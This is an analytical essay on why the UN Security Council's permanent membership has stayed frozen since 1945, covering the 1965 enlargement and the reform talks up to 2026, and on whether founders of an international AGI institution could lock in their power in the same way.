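# The UN Security Council's frozen membership and what it suggests about power in an AGI institution

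## The Charter's rules and the enlargement of 1965

The United Nations Security Council is the part of the UN that can give governments orders. Its powers come from the Charter, the treaty that fifty countries signed in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, and its main job is to keep or restore international peace. Five of its fifteen members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent. They hold their seats without election, and any one of them can defeat a decision by voting against it. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

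The same five countries have held the Security Council's permanent seats since 1945. The UN has since grown from 51 members to 193, but governments have enlarged the Council only once, in 1965, by four elected seats. That record now interests people who expect governments to found an international body for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. It raises the question of whether the founders of such a body would keep their initial shares of power for as long as the five have. Answering that requires first explaining what protects the five and how the 1965 enlargement happened despite that protection.

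### What the Council decides, and the veto

Security Council decisions bind every UN member, while General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations. The Council can press the parties to a dispute towards a peaceful settlement (Chapter VI of the Charter), and it can impose sanctions or authorise military force against a country that threatens the peace (Chapter VII). A country also needs the Council's recommendation to join the UN, as does a Secretary-General to take office.

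Article 27 gives each member one vote. A procedural matter, such as what goes on the agenda, passes with any nine votes. Everything else needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". That phrase, unchanged since 1945, gives each permanent member a veto, so any one of them can block a proposal that the other fourteen members support. A country that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes under Chapter VI but not from those under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

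### How the five got their seats

The list of permanent members came from the wartime alliance, not from a formula based on population or wealth. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China led that alliance, and they agreed the first full draft of the Charter among themselves at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in the autumn of 1944. The United States and Britain did most of the work. A State Department draft of December 1943 already included a small executive council in which these "Big Four" held vetoes.

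Van der Merwe and Hadshar wrote *Research note on the UN Charter* for the research group Forethought, looking to 1945 for hints about governing AGI. They argue that some veto was close to inevitable. The US Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Congress made clear it would not accept a new organisation without an American veto. The Soviet Union would then want one too, and Stalin demanded it at Yalta in February 1945.

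France was a late addition to the four, largely because Britain, and Churchill in particular, insisted on it. Churchill apparently wanted a second European power to offset American influence within the Western camp. The French needed persuading to accept.

The evidence for this account of how France got its seat is thin. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe their note as twenty hours' work, drawn mainly from two histories, and it contains at least one error. They write that the United States was using its veto within a couple of years of the founding, but when Senator J. William Fulbright and Secretary of State Dean Rusk talked in 1965, both took it for granted that the country had never used it. The broad story about France is probably right, but the details of who wanted what, and when, are less certain.

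### The amendment rule

The UN's founding balance consists of the seats, votes and vetoes set in 1945. Changing it requires amending the Charter under Article 108, which specifies whose consent is needed.

An amendment must first win the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members, which today means 129 of 193. The fraction is of all members, not just those present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The veto does not apply at this step, so the Assembly can adopt an amendment even if all five permanent members vote against it.

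Each government then has to ratify the text by its own constitutional procedure; in the United States, that takes two thirds of the Senate. The amendment comes into force when two thirds of the UN's members have ratified it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council" (the article as quoted in the protocol on the 1965 change; United Nations, 1966). It then binds every member, including those that voted against it.

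The ratification rule in Article 108 protects the five permanent members better than the veto does. A permanent member has to vote against a Council decision in public to stop it, but it can stop an amendment by simply not ratifying it. Article 108 sets no deadline for ratifying and doesn't require a state to give reasons for not doing so. Article 108 is also part of the Charter, so loosening it would take the consent of the same five members.

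Article 109 provides a second route to amendment, through a conference to review the Charter. Senator Claiborne Pell, who had attended the San Francisco conference, recalled at a Senate hearing that delegates there thought the Charter imperfect and expected to review it within ten years (Committee on Foreign Relations, *United Nations Charter Amendments*, 1965). Two thirds of the Assembly, together with any nine members of the Council, can call a review conference of all UN members, and no permanent member can veto the call. The conference can recommend any change by a two-thirds vote. But the change then needs ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members, so any one of the five can still block it, as under the first route.

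Nobody has ever convened the conference. Rusk told Pell that the Soviet Union in particular had ruled out fundamental change, and that if governments had to negotiate a charter in 1965, they could not agree even on the one they had.

### The vote of December 1963

The Security Council's six elected seats were shared by 46 countries in 1945 and by 109 twenty years later. Lyndon Johnson (1965), in *Special Message to the Senate on Amendments to the United Nations Charter*, attributed the growth in membership to the "peaceful dismantling of empires" and noted that African and Asian states had gone from 13 of 51 members to 61 of 114. Seats were so scarce that countries were splitting two-year terms. Poland served one year and then gave way to Turkey, as Romania did to the Philippines and Czechoslovakia to Malaysia.

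African and Asian governments drafted a resolution to add four elected seats to the Security Council. A committee approved it on 16 December 1963 without the support of any permanent member. According to the UN General Assembly's summary record, one delegate in the committee appealed to the smaller powers in particular, because the obstacle was a possible great-power veto.

The next afternoon, at the closing meeting of the session, the Soviet Union and France asked the full Assembly to put off the vote. The sponsors refused. The Ethiopian delegate said that countries under-represented since the UN began wanted at least to put their position on record. The delegate of the United Arab Republic (Egypt) proposed passing the amendment first, then talking to the permanent members about ratifying it once everyone knew what the world wanted.

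The resolution passed by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. The verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963), contains the roll call. The UN library's entry for the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Question of equitable representation on the Security Council* (1963), lists the same totals. The ratification dates below come from the UN's treaty register, the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*.

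| Permanent member | Vote, 17 December 1963 | Ratified in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| China (government in Taipei) | For | 2 August |
| France | Against | 24 August |
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August |

Just one of the five permanent members voted for the only enlargement the Security Council has ever had, but all five ratified it within twenty-one months.

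### Why the others came round

The Soviet Union argued that no amendment could be lawful until the Communist government in Beijing could ratify it. That government had ruled mainland China since 1949, but the Nationalist government in Taipei still held China's seat. Albania's delegate called the objection a pretext and quoted Chinese statements to show that Beijing had never opposed enlargement.

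Fourteen months later the Soviet Union became the first permanent member to ratify. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, attributed the reversal mainly to "Afro/Asian pressure". This is an American interpretation of Soviet motives, and Rusk admitted to the Senate that Moscow had offered no explanation. But it fits the circumstances. The Soviet Union was courting the new states, and Beijing had announced that it would not object if the Charter was amended before it got its seat, so the legal argument no longer served to defend anyone.

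Britain was the easy case. Bundy described the British as willing to ratify and waiting for Washington only out of courtesy. On 29 March 1965 a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the government intended to ratify (Hansard, 1965), and it did so almost three months before the United States.

Washington's official reason for abstaining was that the numbers had been settled too late for proper study. Rusk added that there had been no time to consult the Senate, and Fulbright, who chaired the hearing, replied that he had never heard of such deference before. In arguing for ratification, Johnson publicly told senators that the amendments were fair and realistic and left the veto alone, while Bundy privately listed what would happen without them.

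Elected seats were reserved for particular regions only by custom, and the General Assembly filled them by a vote that no permanent member could veto. If the Council did not grow, African and Asian countries had enough votes to "raid" the seats that Western Europe and Latin America considered theirs, and the United States would be blamed for the delay. Blocking the amendment would therefore not have preserved the old Council, because the new majority controlled who filled the elected seats, and the permanent members cared about those seats.

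Rusk had also calculated that, with the West Europeans and Latin Americans on its side, the United States would need one African or Asian vote to reach nine, and none to block a decision.

France's reasons for ratifying are harder to determine. Its delegate had objected in 1963 to the timing and the lack of unanimity, but had said that France hoped to see the Council enlarged. By late August 1965 three of the other four permanent members had ratified, so little of that objection still applied. This may be why France ratified, but that is a guess.

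The treaty register shows that Article 108's requirement for ratification by every permanent member took longer to meet than its requirement for ratification by two thirds of all members. By the end of July, more than the necessary 76 countries had ratified the amendments, but three permanent members had not: China (then represented by the government in Taipei), France and the United States. The amendments came into force on 31 August, when the American ratification arrived, one day before the Assembly's target date.

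The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary declared that Taipei's ratification had no legal force. If they were right, a permanent member had not ratified the amendments, so Article 108 had not been satisfied. But the international lawyer Schwelb (1966) noted in *The 1963/1965 Amendments to the Charter of the United Nations* that the Soviet mission never drew that conclusion. Everyone wanted the larger Council by then, and nobody pursued the objection.

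### What the enlargement did to voting power

The Council grew from 11 seats to 15, and the number of votes needed for a decision rose from 7 to 9. The Assembly divided the ten elected seats by region: five for Africa and Asia, two for Latin America, two for Western European and other states, and one for Eastern Europe.

One way to measure a member's voting power is the Shapley–Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published in 1954. If the members vote yes one after another, at some point one member's vote turns a losing proposal into a winning one. That is the deciding vote. A member's index is the share of all possible voting orders in which it casts the deciding vote.

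On the old Council, a decision needed seven of the eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If members vote for a proposal one at a time, an elected member casts the deciding vote only when it votes seventh and all five permanent members have already voted. Otherwise, the last permanent member to vote decides. There are 462 ways to choose the permanent members' five places out of eleven, and in 6 of them all five places fall within the first six. The elected members together therefore cast the deciding vote in 6/462, or 1/77, of the possible orders, and the permanent members in the other 76/77.

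In the same count for the new Council, the five permanent members are all in the first eight places and an elected member is ninth. This happens in 56 of the 3,003 ways to place the permanent members, or 8/429.

| | Before 1965 | After 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Elected votes needed, with all five in favour | 2 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Index of all elected members together | 1/77 (1.3%) | 8/429 (1.9%) |
| Index of one elected member | 0.22% | 0.19% |
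| Index of the five together | 76/77 (98.7%) | 421/429 (98.1%) |

By this measure, the five permanent members together lost about half a percentage point of power. The elected members gained a little as a group, but each had slightly less power than an elected member had before, because the group's power was now divided among ten members instead of six.

The index is not a reliable measure of power to two decimal places, because it treats every voting order as equally likely and countries do not vote at random. Rusk's count of friendly West Europeans and Latin Americans was a better guide to 1965 than any average over orders. The calculation also leaves out procedural votes, where there is no veto and the index is each member's share of the seats. On those votes, the five permanent members' combined share fell from 5/11 (45%) to 5/15 (33%), which is a real loss. A seat also has benefits that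 no count of votes measures, such as being in the room while others draft the text.

The most serious omission is abstention. The calculation allows only yes and no votes, so it counts a permanent member's abstention as a veto, which the Council does not do.

### Changes without amendment

Read literally, "the concurring votes of the permanent members" means that all five must vote in favour. From 1946 on, however, the Council did not count a permanent member's abstention as a veto, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice as settled. As an example, Rusk told the senators that of the five resolutions that mattered in the Congo crisis of the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had supported three, vetoed one and abstained on one. Under the literal reading, the abstention would also have blocked a resolution.

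Since the enlargement of 1965, the practice has allowed the elected members to pass a decision on their own if all five permanent members abstain. The six elected members before 1965 could not reach the required seven votes by themselves, but the ten since then can reach the required nine. The index does not account for this possibility at all.

Two of the five permanent seats have also changed hands, in a sense. Beijing's supporters had argued for years that giving it China's seat would recognise a founding member's right to its own place, not admit a new member. A simple majority of the Assembly could therefore decide the matter, according to their argument as the United Nations recorded it in 1963. On 25 October 1971 the Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to seat Beijing's representatives and expel Taipei's. The Charter was not amended, and no permanent member could veto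 the result.

Russia's succession involved even less formal procedure. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General that Russia, with the backing of most of the other former Soviet republics, would continue the Soviet membership, including the Council seat. No government forced a vote, and Russia's diplomats took over the seat. The treaty register now lists the Soviet ratification of February 1965 under "Russian Federation", but Article 23 of the Charter still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members.

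## The reform plans that failed, 1997 to 2026

China's seat and the Soviet one could change hands because neither change needed an amendment, but giving other countries seats of their own would need one. The Maldives and nine other states put enlargement back on the General Assembly's agenda in 1979, as the Maldivian delegate recalled in June 2026 at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary on the intergovernmental negotiations*. In December 1993 the Assembly created a working group open to every member. Since then diplomats have produced a compromise plan and three rival drafts, and have begun a negotiation that is now in its eighteenth year. The Assembly has not voted on any of these plans, so no permanent member has had to decide whether to ratify one.

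| Plan | New permanent seats | Their veto | New elected seats | Total size | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razali, 1997 | 5 | None | 4 | 24 | No vote |
| G4, 2005 | 6 | Left to a review after 15 years | 4 | 25 | No vote |
| African Union, 2005 | 6 | Yes | 5 | 26 | No vote |
| Uniting for Consensus, 2005 | 0 | – | 10 | 25 | No vote |
| African Model, 2026 | 2 for Africa | Yes | 2 for Africa | 19, before other regions' seats | Under discussion |

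### Razali's compromise

Razali Ismail, the Malaysian diplomat who presided over the Assembly in 1996–97, presented his plan on 20 March 1997. Penketh (1997) reported for Agence France-Presse that the working group had by then talked for more than three years without agreeing on the number of new members or on the veto. The draft resolution, which Global Policy Forum archived, would have added nine seats, five of them permanent. Three of the permanent seats would have gone to developing countries, one each in Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The other two would have gone to industrial countries, which The Independent took to mean Germany and Japan.

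In a statement that the United Nations (1997) released the same day, Razali explained that no country would become a permanent member unless four others, in the same regional pattern, also won two thirds of the Assembly's votes. This ruled out what diplomats called the "quick fix" of seating Germany and Japan and leaving everyone else for later. It also meant that if one region could not produce a winner, no country from any region would gain a permanent seat.

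The plan would have taken very little power from the existing permanent members, because the new members would have had no veto. If a Council of 24 kept today's ratio of nine votes in fifteen, it would need 15 votes for a decision. The original five would then hold 95% of the voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index, compared with 98% now. (A threshold of 14 votes gives 97%, and one of 16 gives 93%.) Each new permanent member would have a quarter of one per cent, the same as a country elected for two years. In terms of voting power, Razali's plan offered Germany or India little more than freedom from elections.

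Much of the opposition came from countries that expected no permanent seat. Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and Egypt had been organising against new permanent seats since about 1995, in a group called the Coffee Club. The news agency IPS reported that Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, wanted the Assembly to consider the proposals by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, for more elected seats.

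The United States was also an obstacle. Its ambassador, Bill Richardson, said it would accept a Council of at most 21 seats, enough for five new permanent members and a single elected one. Razali called this "absurd" and complained later in the year that the Americans had "not moved one inch on the numbers". In December 1997 Singapore's delegate blamed the permanent members in general, telling the Assembly that the key difficulties came from the contradictions and ambiguities in their positions, and that the Charter gave them a decisive influence (United Nations, 1997).

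So rival middle powers helped to keep the plan from a vote, though they did not defeat it alone, and the permanent members never had to go beyond bargaining.

### Resolution 53/30

The opponents then turned to the voting rule. On important questions the Assembly normally needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count. Article 108 requires two thirds of all members, but only to amend the Charter. Razali had wanted the Assembly to approve an outline of the reform first and amend the Charter later. His opponents feared that the outline would pass under the easier rule, and that holdouts would then find it hard to resist the amendment.

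The UN had 185 members in 1998. If 45 had abstained or stayed away, a resolution would have needed 94 votes under the ordinary rule and 124 under Article 108.

On 20 November 1998, the Assembly debated a draft resolution that cited a recent summit of Non-Aligned leaders, who wanted the Article 108 majority for any resolution with implications for the Charter (United Nations, 1998). One delegate respected the leaders' position as a political decision but doubted that its exact wording belonged in an Assembly resolution. Canada, a sponsor of the draft, answered that the text would settle a destabilising question about majorities without prejudging any reform (United Nations, 1998).

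Three days later the Assembly adopted Resolution 53/30, which requires the votes of two thirds of all UN members to pass any resolution or decision on the Council's membership. The rule is neutral on its face, as Canada said, but in practice it helps whoever prefers the present Council, because absences and abstentions now count against a reform from the first resolution onwards.

### The three drafts of 2005

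Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, wanted governments to settle the question of Council reform before the September 2005 summit for the UN's sixtieth anniversary. By late July three groups had submitted drafts.

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, each wanted a permanent seat and supported one another's bids. Their draft proposed six new permanent seats, in effect four for themselves and two for Africa. The G4 argue that the Council should reflect today's distribution of power, and that adding only elected seats would leave the real decisions with the five permanent members. In a June 2026 debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council* (2026), India's delegate said that a reform limited to elected seats would border on failure because it would not change how those five decide. To win votes in 2005, however, the G4 agreed that new permanent members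 would not use a veto unless a review fifteen years later gave them one.

The African Union had adopted its own position, the Ezulwini Consensus, in March 2005. It is named after the valley in Swaziland (now Eswatini) where ministers drafted it. It claims at least two permanent seats with full rights, including the veto, and five elected seats, of which Africa already has three. The African Union would choose the candidates. African governments oppose the veto in principle, but they argue that as long as it exists every permanent member should have it, because an African seat without a veto would repeat the inequality it was meant to repair. The United Nations' *Revised Co-Chairs' Elements Paper on Convergences and Divergences*, a 2025 summary of everyone's positions, still lists this position as a separate option.

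Uniting for Consensus, the Coffee Club's successor, proposed ten more elected seats and no new permanent ones, with elected members allowed to stand for immediate re-election. The group argues that only regular elections make a Council member answerable to everyone else. This is a serious argument, since nobody can vote out a permanent member whatever it does.

The argument also serves the interests of the countries that make it. Pakistan does not want India to have a permanent seat, and South Korea has a long quarrel with Japan. If Germany got a permanent seat, Italy would be the largest Western European country without one. Argentina and Mexico have similar worries about Brazil. Principle and self-interest would lead the group to vote the same way, so we can't tell from its votes which matters more.

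The African and G4 drafts divided the six new permanent seats among the regions in the same way. They differed over one extra elected seat for Africa and over the veto, which mattered far more. Under the African draft, eleven countries would have had a veto. Together they would have held almost all the power on the index, about an eleventh each, leaving the original five with about 45%. Under the G4 draft, the five would have kept between 96% and 98%, at least until the review, depending on whether the Council needed 15 votes or 14. The range is the same for the Uniting for Consensus draft because it had the same number of seats and vetoes. By this measure, only the African draft would have greatly reduced the original five's power, and the bitter dispute between the G4 and Uniting for Consensus was over who would have to stand for election.

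G4 and African foreign ministers met in London in late July and nearly agreed on a joint text that would not give new permanent members an immediate veto. An African Union summit in Addis Ababa rejected the compromise on 4 August.

After that the G4 had no realistic chance of passing their draft. The UN had 191 members, so a draft needed 128 votes. Without the 53 African members and the twelve sponsors of the Uniting for Consensus draft, only 126 countries remained, so the G4 would have lost even if all of them had supported it. Neither rival draft looked likely to get the majority it needed either, and none of the three groups asked for a vote.

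The permanent members were split over the G4 draft. France co-sponsored it. China campaigned against it, mainly to keep Japan out. The United States supported Japan's bid but not the whole package, and it also urged countries to oppose the draft. China, the United States or both would quite possibly have refused to ratify it, but the draft failed before it reached ratification.

### Negotiations without a text

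In September 2008 the Assembly tried another format, setting up the Intergovernmental Negotiations through decision 62/557. They cover five subjects: categories of membership, the veto, regional representation, the Council's size and working methods, and its relationship with the Assembly. Their mandate is to seek a solution with "the widest possible political acceptance". The talks opened in early 2009, and the UN's official page on them, *Reform of the Security Council*, lists seventeen decisions to continue them, one for each session up to 2025. The Assembly made the eighteenth orally on 28 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026).

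In all that time the negotiators have never had a negotiating text, meaning a single draft that governments amend line by line until they can accept it. They came closest in July 2015, when the Assembly's President circulated a document setting out states' proposals. Some governments did not want their proposals in the main text, so their positions appear in six letters in an annex, according to the covering letter (United Nations, 2015).

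Governments also disagree about whether to start drafting a text. The G4, the Nordic and Benelux countries and the L.69 Group, a set of developing countries that favour new permanent seats, want to start. Uniting for Consensus, the African Group and the Arab Group want agreement on the principles first. Speaking for the L.69 Group in June 2026, the delegate of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines said that governments had nothing to trade until their positions were in one document. Egypt's delegate said that drafting could not begin without a preliminary agreement on fundamentals, which did not yet exist.

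Both positions are reasonable, but a group that demands agreement on fundamentals in advance can prevent the bargaining from starting, because the bargaining ought to produce that agreement.

African governments disagree about when drafting should begin. The African Group wants consensus on all five subjects before any drafting, but South Africa, which also belongs to the L.69 Group, called for text-based negotiations in the same debate.

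### From the Pact for the Future to the African Model

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation. In it, governments promised to treat Africa's lack of representation as a historical injustice and to work towards a "consolidated model", a single outline of a reformed Council. The commitment was weaker than the Secretary-General suggested when he called the Pact's wording on the Council the strongest in a generation. Russia had distanced itself from the consensus on the Pact, and Uniting for Consensus denies that the Pact gave the negotiators any new mandate.

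Two proposals followed in 2026. In January the co-chairs of the talks, the ambassadors of Kuwait and the Netherlands, suggested "fixed regional seats". Regions would keep these seats permanently, but the countries holding them would represent only themselves and would have to win re-election. India objected that this amounted to giving elected members a veto, and the G4 said it was not a compromise, since most countries want real permanent seats.

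On 7 April the co-chairs circulated the African Model, which turned the Ezulwini claim into a formal proposal for two permanent African seats with the veto and two more elected seats. Delegations had waited years for it and welcomed it warmly. But it did not narrow the disagreement over the veto, because the African position was the same as in 2005.

The co-chairs' revised summary of the talks, dated 10 June 2026, disappointed the countries that wanted to move faster. The 2025 version had called the consolidated model "a clear objective". The new one, as delegates quoted it, called the model an important objective but added that governments would first have to bridge "mutually exclusive positions". Brazil replied that nobody had agreed to that condition.

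The G4 also complained that the paper attributed support for new permanent seats to "a significant number" of delegations. By their count, more than 110 countries had supported new seats in both categories during the session, well over the 97 needed for a majority. Italy answered that many countries had not spoken, and that the G4 were counting different positions together, since some supporters want seats for individual countries and others want seats for a region. In a letter published by the United Nations (2025), the previous year's chair had counted statements from nearly 100 member states, including those made on behalf of groups.

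Even if the G4's count of 110 supporters is right, they are 19 short of the 129 votes that Resolution 53/30 requires. Those supporters also don't agree on who should have a veto.

Since September, the talks have produced more speeches but no text. The new Assembly President, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the reform effort and has made African representation a priority, according to IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026). Sevryuk and Kostina (2026), in *Massa veto*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that further meetings were due in December and that a first agreement might follow by the end of the year, which looks optimistic. On 26 October, India's ambassador, P. Harish, told the Assembly that a few countries were using the demand for consensus as a "disguised, de facto veto", according to IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto'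 preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). He pointed out that the 2008 mandate refers to the widest possible acceptance and does not mention consensus.

Harish also insisted that any new permanent member must have the veto for as long as the veto exists. In 2005 India was willing to wait fifteen years for it. India's position is now closer to Africa's. This may help the two campaigns cooperate, but it also makes their combined demand harder for the permanent members to accept.

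### Where the permanent members stand

France is the most generous of the five permanent members. It supports permanent seats for all of the G4 and two for Africa in a Council of 25. Britain supports new seats in both categories, including permanent African representation, and wants to move towards a negotiating text.

Russia favours more seats for developing countries and opposes more for developed ones such as Germany and Japan. In June its delegate said none of the models was promising enough to be the basis for a deal.

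China sees agreement only on adding elected seats, and likes the idea of regional seats that rotate among countries. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Assembly on 22 October that rushing into a consolidated model, a negotiating text or a timetable would only deepen the disputes, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026).

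The American position is the least clear. The United States supported two permanent African seats in 2024, but that was under President Biden, as ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) noted. No American delegate spoke in the open debates of 15 and 16 June 2026.

### Two obstacles

A reform must first win a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly, where the permanent members have no veto, and then be ratified, which any permanent member can block. No plan since 1997 has got past the Assembly stage, so the permanent members' power over ratification does not explain the whole record.

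Any 65 countries can now block a reform by withholding their votes. The African Group has 54 members and Uniting for Consensus has twelve, so together they can stop a G4-style plan without help from any permanent member. They can do this even though their objections differ: the African Group rejects permanent seats without a veto, and Uniting for Consensus rejects new permanent seats for individual countries.

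The two obstacles are linked. Governments know that all five permanent members must ratify any reform, and they shape their proposals accordingly. Razali's plan and the G4 draft would both have denied new members the veto at first. The permanent members can also try to influence the Assembly vote directly, as China and the United States did in 2005. Still, rivalry among the other states gives them less need to oppose reform themselves. France and Britain can support new permanent seats without giving anything up, and China can call for consensus while other states disagree. French and British support may be sincere, but it has not yet been tested.

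More elected seats would be much easier to agree on than new permanent ones. Every government accepts them as part of a wider reform, and in June 2026 Romania suggested adding elected seats first and holding a review conference a few years later. The 1965 enlargement succeeded because it added only elected seats, so no country had to accept a neighbour as a permanent member.

The countries that want permanent seats have good reason to resist a plan that adds only elected ones, because it would remove much of the pressure for further reform. Negotiators follow the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. India complains that defenders of the present Council use this principle to block progress, but it also protects India from an enlargement that leaves it out. If 65 of the G4's 110 supporters held out for permanent seats, a plan for elected seats alone would fail as well.

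## The argument that an AGI institution could freeze in the same way

Rivalry among would-be reformers and the consent rule in Article 108 have kept the list of permanent members closed since 1945. Some researchers who expect AGI worry about arrangements that could last much longer, a danger they call lock-in.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines the term "lock-in". A feature of the world becomes locked in at some date if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction would count as lock-in.

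Under this definition, a feature can be locked in even if someone could still change it. The philosopher William MacAskill explains why this is an advantage in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers might be able to change course but never do so, and he thinks such cases are central to what people mean by lock-in. The Council is a small example, because its permanent members could agree to give up their vetoes next week but nobody expects them to.

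In early 1944 it was still unclear whether France would have a permanent seat. By the end of 1945, one group of five countries was far more likely than any other to hold the permanent seats for at least some decades. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider institutions that could last for millions of years.

### Four premises

The argument from the Council to an AGI institution has four premises:

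1. A founding treaty records bargaining power at one date, accidents included.
2. Where the members who gain from the treaty must consent to any change, their shares can outlast the power that won them.
3. The Security Council has shown this for eighty years.
4. AGI could weaken the things that have ended past arrangements, such as foreign intervention, the death of leaders and new technology.

If all four are true, the founders of an AGI institution might keep their initial shares of power much longer than the five permanent members have kept theirs, perhaps forever.

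Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supply the material on AGI, but their case does not rest on the Council. MacAskill builds on their work, and his historical comparison is with the US Constitution. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report how rarely governments have amended the Charter (five amendments, none since 1973) but draw no conclusion from it about lock-in. The material on founding treaties and consent comes mostly from political scientists writing about the UN and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Each part has defenders, but little work has tested whether the parts fit together.

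### What a founding treaty records

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that a state that wins a major war gains a windfall of power and has three broad choices. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that the others will accept. Since 1815, leading states have increasingly chosen to build institutions. They accept some limits on their own power, and in return weaker states commit themselves to rules that suit the leader and should outlast the peak of its power.

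This supports the first premise but also complicates it. Members bargain over the terms of a founding treaty, so the strongest can end up with less power in the institution than its strength would suggest. The United States and France got identical vetoes in 1945, although nobody thought they were equally powerful.

Ikenberry also asks why a weaker state would sign at all, when it could wait for the leader to decline and get better terms. He answers that waiting is dangerous, because the leader may dominate or abandon the weaker state in the meantime. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praised Ikenberry's book but was sceptical of its central idea, that institutions can bind states in this way.

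The role of accident is easy to exaggerate. France's seat owed a good deal to Churchill, but the veto did not depend on any one person. Van der Merwe and Hadshar note that governments in 1945 expected the UN to have a serious military force of its own. This probably made a veto seem even more necessary. (The force never materialised, and the committee meant to direct it was effectively defunct by 1948.) The introduction to *UN Security Council Reform* (Patrick, Mbete and colleagues, 2023) describes the veto as a condition of great-power membership. The great powers accepted a body that could give binding orders, provided it could never give such orders against them.

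An AGI institution with real force would give its strongest members the same worry, so anyone who proposes to found one without a veto has to explain why those members would join. But the need to get the five permanent members to join explains their veto over the Council's decisions better than it explains their veto, with no end date, over every future Charter amendment.

### How consent rules protect founders

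*Why is change so slow?* (Hosli and Dörfler, 2017) argues that founders make institutions rigid on purpose. They cannot know who will have a majority later, so they set high thresholds for change or give themselves vetoes. These rules can also work against the founders, who may later want a change and lack the votes to make it.

Hosli and Dörfler also blame the growth in UN membership. They use the sociologist James Coleman's index, which is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal. The index treats each government's vote as a coin toss. For a two-thirds majority, it falls from 1.2% with 51 members (34 votes needed) to about one in 600,000 with 193 members (129 votes needed).

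That fall comes mostly from treating governments' votes as coin tosses. The more coins are tossed, the less likely it is that two thirds land heads, but governments do not vote independently. In 1963 the index was already below one in a thousand, yet the amendment passed easily. Growth in membership helped that reform, because the new members were the ones who wanted the seats. Since then, the countries outside the Council have stopped wanting the same thing.

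The second premise still holds, because it is only that founders' shares *can* outlast their power. A consent rule makes that possible, but whether it happens also depends on how much the other members want a change and what they can do if they don't get it.

### Frozen seats and moving power

The Council's permanent membership has not kept up with changes in the distribution of power. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20% of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2% and Russia 1.6%. One widely cited index of national capability has ranked Japan above France and Britain since roughly the 1970s. Lipscy, who gives these figures in *Renegotiating the World Order*, calls the pattern the "World War II effect" and also finds it in IMF voting shares and in senior jobs across international organisations.

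Lipscy's explanation is competition. Members with somewhere better to go can threaten to leave, and the institution then has to adjust or lose them. Many organisations can lend for development, so when Japan demanded more influence in the 1980s, it gained it much faster at the World Bank than at the IMF. A rival to the IMF would need a great deal of money at short notice, access to sensitive information and a broad membership to give it political cover. In the Stanford News Service interview *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy said this effectively locks in dissatisfied members, even if they think the IMF is fundamentally unfair.

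The Council is hard to replace too. In his essay for the collection by Patrick and colleagues, Lipscy points out that Japan has no attractive alternative to it. Japan is not in NATO, and the Group of Seven does a different job. Japan is also at a disadvantage whenever it is off the Council. A Japanese diplomat told Lipscy that when a country's elected term ends, the Council takes it off the email list.

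The permanent members have more choice about whether to work through the Council. NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999, with the alliance serving as a second-best source of legitimacy, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's authorisation. France can use its veto to stop the Council from acting, but not to stop the United States from acting alone. Countries without permanent seats are also looking elsewhere. India has joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, both led by China, partly as a hedge. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, a change that did not require amending the UN Charter.

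The Council's seats have frozen more completely than power has. Baccarini (2018), in *Informal Reform of the United Nations Security Council*, similarly argues that lock-in has blocked formal reform while the way the UN makes decisions has continued to evolve. The Council might also lose its importance while keeping the same members. Chesterman (2025), in *Untied Nations?*, asks whether governments still believe in a global legal order anchored in the Council.

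Lipscy's theory suggests that whether an AGI institution freezes depends on the alternatives available to its members. If one body controlled nearly all advanced AI, a dissatisfied country would have nowhere else to go, and the founding shares could last. If several countries could build comparable systems on their own, the body would have to adjust its shares or lose members. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, is one of Lipscy's examples of adjustment.

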